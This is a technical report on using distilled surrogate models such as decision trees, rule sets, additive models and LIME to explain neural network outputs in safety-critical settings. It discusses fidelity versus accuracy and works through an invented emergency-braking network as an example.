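# Distilled Surrogate Models as Explanations of Neural Network Outputs in Safety-Critical Systems

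## What a distilled surrogate is and what it can explain

A distilled surrogate is a small, readable model, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a short weighted sum, that imitates a neural network. Engineers build surrogates because a network computes its output through thousands to billions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow that calculation by reading it. The surrogate takes the same inputs and produces nearly the same outputs through steps a person can follow, and the reader treats those steps as an explanation of the network. Surrogates appeal most in fields where a wrong output can hurt someone, such as medicine, aviation, driving and lending. Whether a surrogate that imitates a network well also shows why the network behaves as it does depends on what "why" means.

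### The parts and the objective

The network being explained is the target network, which papers on distillation call the teacher, and the surrogate is the student. Distillation means training the student on the teacher's outputs instead of the original labels, which are the right answers that people or records supplied. Those outputs can be hard labels or soft targets. A hard label is the decision alone, such as "refuse the loan", and a soft target is the probability or score behind it. Two refusals with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same hard label but very different soft targets.

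Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to imitate a large one on handwritten digits, but left every 3 out of the small network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the scores the large network gave to images of other digits. The benefit shrinks when the teacher is highly confident because, as *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out, its soft targets begin to look like hard ones.

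Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general task in one line:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

The target network is $h$. The surrogate $g$ must come from $\mathcal{G}$, a family of readable models. $L$ measures how much the two models' outputs differ over some set of inputs, $R$ measures the surrogate's complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of complexity.

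Suppose one tree has 4 leaves (end points where the tree gives an answer) and disagrees with the network on 8% of inputs, while another has 20 leaves and disagrees on 3%. If we add a penalty of 0.01 per leaf to the disagreement rate, the small tree's total is 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 and the large tree's is 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23, so we choose the small tree because its total is lower. If the penalty is 0.001 per leaf, the totals are 0.084 and 0.050, and we choose the large tree. Someone has to set the penalty by judging how much a reader can take in.

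A surrogate can match the network well on one set of inputs and badly on another, so a claim that it matches is incomplete without the set of inputs it applies to. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) includes this set in the objective as a named "use set". *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) separates the fitting distribution, the inputs used to train the surrogate, from the evaluation distribution, the inputs on which researchers measure the match.

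### Where the idea came from

Researchers were trying to turn trained networks into rules by the late 1980s; Saito and Nakano's medical diagnosis system dates from 1988. Many later methods worked only on specially designed networks or assumed that each internal unit behaves like an on-off switch. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik dropped both requirements in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, TREPAN, treated the network as a black box, sending it inputs and growing a decision tree from the outputs. Other researchers wanted smaller models, whether or not people could read them. In 2006 Cristian Buciluǎ, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced "model compression", in which one modest network imitates a large ensemble, a group of models that make predictions jointly. The small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just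 as accurate, as Ba and Caruana recounted in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014).

*Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) traces the term "knowledge distillation" to Hinton and colleagues, who also wanted models that need less computation to deploy. On the digit test, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used imitation to explain single outputs with LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around one input. By 2020 distillation was an established branch of explanation research. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) lists it as one of three main families of method, alongside visualisations such as heatmaps and networks that produce an explanation with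 each output.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Vidal and Ferry's formula does not include the true outcome. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's, and its accuracy is how often its outputs match the true outcomes. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, distinguish the two by writing $y$ for the truth, $\hat{y}$ for the network's output, and adding a second hat for the surrogate's output.

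Suppose a network sorts 100 patients into ill and healthy and gets 90 right. Its ten errors are all diabetic patients whom it wrongly labels healthy. A decision tree that reproduces all 100 outputs has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, and one of its branches labels those diabetic patients healthy. That branch describes the network's behavior correctly, even though its diagnosis is wrong. If a doctor corrected the branch, the tree would have 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. It would diagnose patients better but explain the network worse, because it would no longer show the fault that an inspector would want to find.

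High fidelity limits the gap between the network's accuracy and the surrogate's. Only inputs on which their outputs differ can contribute to this gap, so it is at most 100% minus the fidelity. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the tree matched the network in 94.1% of test cases, so the gap could be at most 5.9 percentage points. It was 2.7, with the network at 84.5% accuracy and the tree at 81.8%. However, similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, their tree was correct more often (87.6% of cases) than it matched the network (85.7%).

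Common practice often fails to separate replacing the teacher from explaining it. Hinton and colleagues added a small term to the training objective that rewards the student for matching the true labels, because a student too small to copy the teacher exactly does better if it errs towards the right answer. This is sensible when the student will replace the teacher, but it hides the teacher's mistakes when the student is meant to explain it.

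### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate imitates the network over its whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input, so a different input may need a different surrogate. People use local surrogates because a short formula can often match a complicated function near one input even when no short formula could match it everywhere. The local match can still be poor, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) partly attributes to the habit of making local surrogates linear.

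A local surrogate is limited in scope. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters near one input may not matter overall, and vice versa. They also write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if the surrogate copies the network exactly but not if it only matches on average. A tree that matches the network on 98% of 10,000 inputs still differs on 200, and all 200 may lie in the region that produced the output being explained. This is a serious weakness in a global surrogate because rare situations are often the dangerous ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes how a single model fitted across the whole domain can cause this problem by smoothing away distinct regimes. Herbinger and colleagues study a compromise, the regional surrogate, which divides the inputs by simple rules and fits a separate additive formula in each region.

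### Four claims an explanation might make

Take a network that refuses a loan. Someone who offers an explanation might be claiming any of these:

1. What the network does at this input: it refused this application.
2. How it behaves nearby: it would have approved the same application with £5,000 less debt.
3. What happens inside it: an internal unit that tracks debt pushed the score over the line.
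4. What causes the outcome in the world: heavy debt makes borrowers default.

On its own, a surrogate fitted to a network's inputs and outputs can support statements about what the network does at a given input and how it behaves nearby, but it cannot establish what happens inside the network or what causes defaults.

Running the network shows that it refused the application, so a surrogate isn't needed for that. The surrogate's own decision is still worth checking, because if the surrogate approves the same application, its explanation of the refusal is worthless.

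A surrogate is most useful for explaining how the original model behaves on cases similar to the one in question, provided that its maker measured the match on altered versions of that case. Matching outputs on unaltered cases is weaker evidence than it seems. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured how strongly each model favoured one answer, and how that preference changed when sentences were deleted one at a time. For the typical pair of models, the preferences matched with an $r^2$ of 0.72, where 1 is perfect prediction, but the effects of deletions matched at only 0.45. Part of the higher figure came from both models choosing the same answer, and among questions that both answered correctly, the effects of deletions could match better than the preferences. These models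 were not trained to imitate one another, so the figures can't be used to estimate how well a distilled surrogate would match its original, but they show that two models can give the same answers while depending on different parts of the input.

Claims about the inside of the network are harder to support, because different machinery can compute the same function. Ba and Caruana trained networks with a single layer of non-linear hidden units to imitate an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks that recognise speech sounds. The largest of these shallow networks had an error rate of 20.0%, compared with 19.5% for a single deep convolutional network, although it had no convolutional layers. A reader who inferred the deep network's internal steps from the shallow one would have been wrong. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), a critique of one method for explaining image-and-text models, raises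 the same concern about surrogates in general, that they can perform much like the original model while reasoning differently.

Better evidence about a network's internal workings has to come from interventions, which change an internal value and record how the output changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) formalizes this by treating the network as a structural causal model, a set of variables joined by equations that specify how each is produced from its causes. The variables are the network's internal activations. An explanation is then a surrogate that predicts the results of interventions, and its fidelity is measured by its error on those predictions. A tree fitted only to inputs and outputs makes no such predictions. Ras and colleagues fairly describe it as offering a hypothesis about why the network gave its answer.

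A surrogate is even further from supporting claims about the world, because the network itself may have learned an association that isn't causal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. It was not a neural network, but the lesson also applies to neural networks. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheism group. This was informative about the classifier, but such words have nothing to do with what makes a message atheist.

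Statisticians have long distinguished explanation from prediction. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) lists causation versus association as one difference between explanatory and predictive modelling, and notes that with finite data the best model for prediction may not be the one that best estimates the true process. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) concludes that, for one family of statistical models, predictive success can stand in for explanation only when the candidate models are sufficiently consistent with the real causal structure. The same condition applies to a surrogate fitted to a network, and the surrogate cannot be used to check whether it holds. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends studying the process that generates the data before studying the black box, so that differences between the two become visible.

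### Safety-critical settings and the people who ask

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) defines a critical system as one that directly affects human well-being, life or liberty. This covers machines that move, such as highly automated cars and drones, and software that only advises, such as a program that informs a doctor's choice of treatment. Engineers often reserve "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can injure or kill. Lending is within the scope of this report under the wider definition, and McDermid and colleagues name mortgage applicants among the people affected.

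Different people want explanations at different times. An operator, such as a clinician or a remote pilot, needs to know immediately whether to act on a particular output. An affected person who wants to contest a refusal needs an explanation of it afterwards. Engineers want to find faults across the network's whole range, preferably before release, and regulators have a similar interest when they decide whether to approve the system. After an accident, an investigator has to examine both the single output and the whole system to prevent a recurrence.

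A surrogate cannot meet all of these needs. An operator may need only a sound account of how the system behaves near the present case. An investigator may have to establish which internal fault produced an output and whether that output caused the crash, and a surrogate fitted only to inputs and outputs cannot establish either. The refused applicant may want a justification. McDermid and colleagues hold that explanation methods cannot supply one, because a feature's weight results from training, and people chose the data and decided which errors to tolerate. They also warn that an explanation that looks more rigorous than it is will create unjustified trust.

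### An invented braking network

A surrogate can be checked against an invented network whose rule is known. The example here is a network that controls emergency braking in a car. Its inputs are the gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and the closing speed, which is how fast that gap is shrinking, in metres per second. The network brakes when the gap divided by the closing speed is under 2 seconds, and it does not brake if the gap is steady or growing. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a gap of 30 metres gives 1.5 seconds, so the network brakes. A gap of 50 metres gives 2.5 seconds, so it does not.

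## Fitting a readable model to the network

To build a surrogate, an engineer chooses its form, the features it receives, the inputs to run through the network, the kind of label to record and a limit on its size. Two engineers who choose differently can get different explanations of the same network. The invented braking network is a good example because we know its rule.

### The form of the surrogate

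A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf. Joining those tests with "and" gives a rule. *ReasonX* (2026) treats that rule as the explanation of the tree's output. A rule set contains similar rules without arranging them in a tree. A linear formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Researchers are still developing other types of readable model. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), for example, uses student models built from logic operations such as AND and OR.

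The length of a rule depends on the type of model used to express it. The braking rule amounts to "brake when the gap is less than twice the closing speed", so a linear formula captures it with two weights. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so if its features are gap and closing speed, it can only approximate the rule with a staircase of thresholds.

An additive model is more flexible than a linear formula because it replaces each weight with a curve. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted additive surrogates of this form:

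$$\hat{F}(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

Here $h_0$ is a constant and $h_i$ is the curve for feature $i$. They ran a set of inputs through the network, recorded its output for each, and adjusted the curves to minimise the average squared difference between the surrogate's output and the network's. For classifiers they recorded the logit, the network's score before it is converted to a probability. The reader gets one graph per feature, showing how much each value of that feature adds to or subtracts from the output.

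Tan and colleagues tested whether such curves describe the network or mostly just the data. They trained a large and a small network on the same artificial data. The small network learned the data much less well, and its surrogate's curves lacked the details it had failed to learn. In another experiment, they added 1 to the recorded bicycle rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network and fitted a new surrogate. The new humidity curve had a bump in that range.

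The researchers also used a surrogate to find a fault in a credit network. FICO, a credit-scoring company, had listed 16 features for a contest, each of which should only raise or only lower the output as it increases. The surrogate's curve for one of them, the number of months since the applicant last opened an account, rose where it should have fallen. The researchers confirmed the fault by varying that feature and rerunning the network, whose output rose for 70% of applicants.

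A sum of separate curves cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The bicycle network had learned that demand peaks at commuting times on working days and around midday at weekends, and no single curve for time of day can show both patterns. The additive surrogate's error in predicting rentals was 0.98, compared with 0.38 for the network. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the surrogate's error to 0.60, but the reader then has to study surfaces as well as curves.

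Model-based trees build regional surrogates, which can handle interactions between features. The algorithm fits a linear formula to all the data, finds a split that improves the fit, and repeats this on both sides. Herbinger and colleagues compared four versions on artificial data, using them to imitate statistical models and boosted trees (a sequence of trees that correct one another's errors) rather than neural networks. In one scenario, four regions with a linear rule in each described the data completely. SLIM and GUIDE needed exactly four leaves in every run at the main setting. The other two, MOB and CTree, tended to split on a less useful feature and needed many more leaves for a worse match. All four were hard to keep small when two numerical features interacted smoothly, and for such data Herbinger and colleagues recommend at least trying an additive model with pair terms.

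### The features it receives

The table lists eight states of the invented braking network in order of gap, along with the output of a tree that splits once, at a gap of 20 metres.

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap ÷ speed (s) | Network | Tree with one split on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.60 | brake | brake |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | brake | brake |
| 12 | 5 | 2.40 | don't brake | brake (mismatch) |
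| 15 | 10 | 1.50 | brake | brake |
| 30 | 10 | 3.00 | don't brake | don't brake |
| 35 | 20 | 1.75 | brake | don't brake (mismatch) |
| 50 | 20 | 2.50 | don't brake | don't brake |
| 60 | 20 | 3.00 | don't brake | don't brake |

The tree matches the network in six of the eight states. It brakes needlessly at 12 metres and, far worse, fails to brake at 35 metres when the car is closing at 20 metres per second. Moving the threshold to 11 or 40 metres also gives six matches, and no threshold on gap gives more, because braking and non-braking states alternate as the gap grows. The best single split on closing speed matches only five. But if the engineer supplies gap divided by closing speed as a feature, any threshold between 1.75 and 2.40 seconds matches all eight.

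A tree without the new feature needs at least six leaves to match all eight. One such tree brakes below 10 metres at speeds under 7.5 metres per second, below 22.5 metres at speeds from 7.5 to 15, and below 42.5 metres at higher speeds. It would mislead a reader into thinking that the network has three speed bands. At 25 metres and 14 metres per second, the time gap is about 1.8 seconds, so the network brakes, but the tree does not.

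Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, found the same dependence on features in a harder problem. They trained models to predict how many real roots a degree-five polynomial has. With only the coefficients as inputs, a neural network reached 84.3% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) and a decision tree reached 59.9%. When they supplied a feature that counts how often the polynomial changes sign from one turning point to the next, the tree reached 84.2%.

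They also distilled a network into a tree that matched it on 98.9% of test cases and depended almost entirely on this feature. However, that network had received the feature as an input, along with 62 others, so the result does not show that a network trained only on coefficients learns to compute the sign changes. Their tests on simpler polynomials suggest that such a network learns a rougher rule. When they made the coefficients up to ten times larger, its accuracy on degree-four polynomials fell from 95.4% to 83.1%, while a tree using the exact algebraic features still got every case right. A well-chosen feature can therefore make a surrogate short and faithful on familiar inputs even when the network computes something different.

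### The inputs to run through the network

The network can label any input, so the engineer isn't limited to the data that trained it. The range of inputs matters because the braking tree, which matched the network on all eight states, can still be wrong when the car ahead pulls away. The closing speed is then negative. A gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of −5 give a ratio of −6, which is under 2, so the tree brakes when the network does not. None of the eight states has a growing gap. Adding one such state would reveal the error, and using closing speed divided by gap, with braking above 0.5, would fix it.

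Craven and Shavlik built their 1995 program TREPAN around the ability to get more labels. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows: if every split halves the data, 1,000 examples leave about 16 in each branch after six splits. TREPAN instead generates new examples wherever it needs them:

1. It labels the training examples with the network's decisions.
2. It chooses the leaf where a split could improve fidelity most, by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those that the tree gets wrong. A leaf that receives 10% of inputs and mismatches half of them scores 0.05, so it comes before a leaf that receives 40% and mismatches a tenth, which scores 0.04.
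3. It generates inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf and labels them with the network, until it has at least 1,000 examples there.
4. It finds the best single test and tries to extend it to an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. It stops splitting a leaf once it is statistically confident that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same decision. It stops altogether at 15 internal nodes, the points where the tree applies a test.

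On the task of recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes and matched the network in 92.4% of test cases. C4.5, a standard program of the time that learned from the original labels, produced trees with 155 internal nodes and slightly lower accuracy. Node counts understate the size of TREPAN's trees because each m-of-n test contains several conditions. TREPAN's trees had 36 conditions on this task, compared with 155 for C4.5, but on a dataset of votes in the US Congress the two programs' trees had about the same number.

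TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can generate combinations that never occur, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, reduced this problem by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data and drawing new inputs from the clusters, which keeps some of the relationships between features. At each node of the tree, their method draws inputs that satisfy the tests above that node, labels them with the original model and picks the split that best separates the labels.

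With enough samples, the tree provably converges to the one that the same procedure would build if it knew the input distribution exactly. This removes errors due to small samples, but it does not guarantee a close match to the network. The procedure picks each split greedily, without looking ahead, so a different tree of the same size might match the network better.

They compared their trees with trees that the standard CART algorithm fitted to the model's outputs on the training inputs alone, allowing 31 nodes in both cases. On a neural network that classified wines by origin, their tree had a slightly higher fidelity score, 0.913 against 0.905, where 1 is a perfect match. On cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, their tree agreed with the original controller in 86.8% of test states and CART's in 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, theirs earned a reward of 190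 and CART's earned 35.6, against 200 for the original. Two trees that differ by three points in average agreement can behave very differently if the mismatches fall on critical states. VIPER, a later method for control policies, therefore gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm.

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether the trees expose known faults. They trained random forests, which are groups of decision trees, to predict whether a cancer would return within 24 months, and wrongly included the time until it returned as an input, which reveals the answer. Across ten splits of the data, all ten extracted trees used this input, six of them in the top test. The trees were less reliable at exposing weaker influences, so a feature's absence from a small tree does not show that the model ignores it. In forests that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale,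 gender appeared in seven of ten extracted trees. Changing gender shifted the predicted grade by 0.49 points on average in those seven forests, and by 0.25 in the three whose trees left it out.

All these methods use only the network's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that access to the network's internals can make the search easier. Its algorithm distils a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, and it is faster than known methods that rely on data or queries. The algorithm depends on the network's activations encoding the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear way, which an engineer would have to check for each network.

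### Fitting without the training data

Privacy rules sometimes keep the training data from people who want an explanation. Those people could instead fit a surrogate to random inputs labelled by the network, but *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail badly. It describes a tree fitted this way to a network that predicts credit-card default. The tree's fidelity was 82.7% on the random inputs, the only figure someone without the real data would have seen, but 25.3% on real clients, because it predicted default for almost all of them. The test at the top of the tree was whether a past payment exceeded 373,000, which was true of 6 clients out of 30,000.

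Their alternative, the I-Net, is a second neural network that takes the first network's weights as input and produces a decision tree. To train it, they generate many artificial datasets, train a network on each and collect the weights. They adjust the I-Net until its trees match those networks on the artificial data. Explaining a new network then requires only its weights. On eight real datasets, the I-Net's trees had a mean fidelity of 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best of three random-sampling methods, although random sampling had higher fidelity on two of the datasets.

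The credit result is less impressive than the averages. The I-Net tree matched the network on 75.8% of real cases. The failed tree predicted default for nearly all clients and matched the network on 25.3%, so the network must predict default for roughly a quarter of them. A tree that always predicted "no default" would therefore match about 75%, almost as many as the I-Net tree.

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) had more success with random inputs on three medical datasets. They kept each feature within its original range and fitted rule sets to the network's outputs. These rules were usually a few percentage points less accurate than rules fitted on real patients' data, and 7.5 points less accurate in the worst case, breast cancer. They attribute the loss to the rules also copying the network's erratic behaviour in regions where it had little training data.

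How closely a surrogate must match the network on rare inputs depends on the surrogate's purpose. Marton and colleagues argue that it should match the network where real cases are common, and that a mismatch elsewhere matters less. This is reasonable for a bank that wants to understand its ordinary decisions. It is a poor policy for emergency braking, because near-crashes are rare in driving records but are the situations the network is meant to handle. A braking surrogate needs data from both recorded driving and deliberately generated dangerous states, with fidelity reported separately for each.

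### Hard labels or soft targets

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, designed a tree that can learn from soft targets. An ordinary tree sends an input left or right. At node $i$ of a soft tree, the input $x$ goes right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w_i$ determine how much each feature counts, $b_i$ shifts the threshold, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

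One such node can reproduce the braking rule from the raw inputs. Suppose the gap has a weight of −1, the closing speed has a weight of 2, $b_i$ is 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the right branch means "brake". With a gap of 35 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the sum is 40 − 35 = 5 and the probability of braking is 0.993. With a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the sum is −2 and the probability is 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the node classifies all eight states in the table correctly because its test combines both features.

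Each leaf of a soft tree holds a fixed probability for every class. Frosst and Hinton choose the tree's size first, then adjust all its weights and leaf probabilities together so that the leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching them, match a target that mixes the network's probabilities with the true label. They classify a new input using only the most probable leaf, so the explanation is the list of tests on the path to that leaf. Averaging all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but every node would then be part of the explanation.

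On handwritten digits, a soft tree eight levels deep got 94.45% right when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when also trained on the network's outputs. The network itself got 99.21%. On a dataset of printed letters, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks it was distilled from got 95.9%. Frosst and Hinton wanted a replacement for the network, so they reported accuracy and not fidelity, but the accuracy figures still set an upper limit on fidelity. The letter tree and the group of networks differ by 14.9 points of accuracy, so they agree on at most 85.1% of cases, and the tree would wrongly explain at least one output in seven.

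Soft targets can also produce a worse student if the engineer converts them to labels carelessly. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that chooses how to reconnect parts of a power grid. For each grid state, they drew three actions at random according to the network's probabilities and used them as labels, so the same state could have conflicting labels. A tree with 100 leaves agreed with the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, agreed in only 63.3%. They think it likely that the small tree learned the most common action while the forest blended the conflicting ones. Using the network's preferred action as the label would have avoided the conflict.

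### The size limit

Fidelity usually rises as a surrogate grows, though the power-grid forest is an exception. When Herbinger and colleagues used SLIM to imitate boosted trees on data with a smooth interaction, SLIM trees with an average of 2.3 leaves reached an $R^2$ of 0.963, those with 7.3 leaves reached 0.981, and those with 14.3 leaves reached 0.991. The last step almost doubles the number of formulas a person has to read and raises $R^2$ by 0.01. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the remaining errors are.

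Surrogates are often larger than they need to be. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti and colleagues produced rule sets with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates. When they selected only for agreement with the network, the rule sets for a diabetes dataset averaged 101 to 197 conditions, depending on how they divided the data. When they also selected for brevity, the averages fell to between 6 and 14, and accuracy on patients similar to those in the training data changed by less than one percentage point.

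These accuracies measure how often the rules match patients' true diagnoses, not how often they match the network's outputs. On breast-cancer cases with extreme measurements, one group of rule sets averaged 90.9% accuracy and the network averaged 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues count this as a success because the rules generalise better than the network. But the rules explain the network poorly on these cases, since they can agree with it on at most 85% of them.

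When a small surrogate matches the network poorly, *Context-Adaptive Inference* suggests adding structure, such as requiring that an output never fall as a certain feature rises. If only a complex surrogate matches well enough, it recommends adding readable summaries, though a summary is one step further from the network than the surrogate itself. *ReasonX* attaches a fidelity figure to each leaf, which helps readers see which rules to distrust.

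Another option is to fit a separate surrogate for each case. Like LIME, *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses a new short linear formula each time. In its worked example, these formulas had a prediction error of 5.59, close to the original model's 5.25, while a single linear formula for all cases had an error of 10.81.

### Images and text

A person can read a tree that tests whether pixel 4,017 is darker than some threshold, but learns nothing from it. Frosst and Hinton's tree for handwritten digits avoids this problem because its weights form a picture when laid out as an image. One node that separates 3s from 8s responds to ink in the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. This works because the digits are all centred and about the same size. A pedestrian can appear anywhere in a street scene and at any size, so a fixed pattern of pixels can't identify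 one.

For such networks, the engineer first needs features that people can name. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than 30 ways to find them in image networks. A typical method starts with images that people have labelled for a concept such as "leg". It records the activations these images produce in one layer and fits a simple model, often linear, to predict from the activations whether a leg is present. The model's weights define a direction in the layer that represents "leg". Other methods group similar activations first, and people then name the groups. A surrogate can then use rules such as "if a head and legs are present, report a pedestrian".

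Text raises a similar problem. Whether a word is present is easy to understand, but its effect can depend on the words around it, as with "safe" in "not safe". A rule based on a concept, such as "the writer reports chest pain", is more useful than one based on a list of words, provided the concept can be detected reliably.

Concept detectors add their own errors. If a rule uses three concepts, and each concept's detector is right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three are right in only about 86% of cases. Even an accurate detector shows only that the information is present in the layer, and the network may not use it. Some recent surrogates add causal structure between concepts to address this.

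## Explaining one output

An explanation read from a surrogate describes the surrogate's own decision. It can explain the network's output only if the two models agree on that input, so an engineer should check this first. For example, the invented braking network brakes at a gap of 35 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second. The tree that splits once, at a gap of 20 metres, does not brake there. Its explanation would be that the gap is long enough, which cannot explain why the network braked. Whenever the two models disagree on an input, the user should be told that the surrogate cannot explain the output, instead of being shown a rule.

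With soft targets, the check needs a tolerance for the difference between the two outputs. If the network gives a probability of 0.95 and the surrogate gives 0.55, both are above 0.5, but the surrogate wrongly makes the case look borderline. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* calls the absolute difference between the outputs at the explained input the "exact error". It recommends examining this error as well as the average match, because a surrogate can match the network well across a neighbourhood but less well at the explained input in its centre.

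### Reading each form

A tree's explanation of one output is the rule along the path that the input takes. For the braking state above, the six-leaf tree gives "closing speed above 15 and gap below 42.5, so brake". *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for high-dimensional Datasets* (2022) reads rules from trees this way but trains them on the true labels instead of the network's outputs, so agreement with the network is even less certain than usual.

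A path can include conditions that make no difference to the output. At a gap of 8 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the six-leaf tree's path is "speed under 7.5 and gap below 10, so brake". But the tree also brakes at any higher speed when the gap is 8 metres. A reader who took the low speed as part of the reason for braking would be mistaken, since a lower speed makes braking less necessary.

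An additive surrogate gives one number per feature, the height of that feature's curve at the input's value. The braking score from the soft-tree example, twice the closing speed minus the gap, is 5 at 35 metres and 20 metres per second: speed adds 40 and the gap subtracts 35. We could also measure each feature from its average over the eight states in the earlier table, which is 12.5 metres per second for speed and 27.5 metres for the gap. The constant is then −2.5, speed adds 15 and the gap subtracts 7.5, which again gives 5. Speed and gap contribute almost equal amounts in the first account, but speed contributes twice as much as the gap in the second. Both accounts are correct, so the reader needs to know which baseline was used.

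A local linear fit gives a coefficient for each feature. Suppose 1 means "brake" and 0 means "don't brake", and near our state the fit has coefficients of 0.05 per metre per second of closing speed and −0.025 per metre of gap. Because the units differ, the sizes of the coefficients don't show which feature is more important. Across the eight states, the gap varies by 52 metres and the speed by only 15 metres per second, so the gap can change the fit's output by 1.3 and the speed by 0.75. Some displays multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, as Christoph Molnar does in the textbook chapter *LIME*, and these again need a baseline.

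The last form is a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. At 20 metres per second, the braking network stops braking when the gap grows from 35 to 40 metres. It also stops if the gap stays at 35 metres and the speed falls to 17.5 metres per second, or if the gap grows to 36 metres and the speed falls to 18. In each case, the gap divided by the speed is 2 seconds. Which change is smallest depends on how many metres of gap we count as equal to one metre per second.

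An engineer can find a counterfactual on the surrogate, but must then test it by running the changed input through the network, which takes one query. At a gap of 20 metres and a speed of 14 metres per second, both the network and the six-leaf tree brake. At 22.5 metres the tree stops braking, but the network still brakes because the time gap is only 1.6 seconds. The tree's counterfactual is therefore false, even though the tree passed the first check. If a change does flip the network's output, it is a valid counterfactual for the network however the engineer found it, although a smaller change might also work.

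### How LIME explains an output

LIME, the method from Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a new surrogate for every output it explains:

1. It perturbs the input, making many altered copies. For text it deletes words at random, and for images it greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It queries the network with each copy and records the output.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original.
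4. It fits a short linear formula to the weighted copies. In the original version, it first selects a fixed number of features, then finds their coefficients by least squares.

The objective, with $h$ for the network and $g$ for the surrogate, is

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(h(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

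Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ represents that copy in terms a person can read, such as a list of which words remain. $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ is the neighbourhood width. A copy one width from $x$ has a weight of 0.37, and a copy two widths away has a weight of 0.02. $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for formulas that use no more than the chosen number of features and to infinity for longer ones.

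The braking coefficients above come from a very small version of this procedure. It uses four copies of the state, with the gap 10 metres shorter or longer and the speed 5 metres per second lower or higher. All four are equally far from the original, so they get the same weight. The network outputs 1 (brake) for three of them and 0 for the copy at 45 metres and 15 metres per second. Its output averages 1 at the shorter gap and 0.5 at the longer one, a fall of 0.5 over 20 metres, or 0.025 per metre. The same calculation for speed gives a rise of 0.05 per metre per second.

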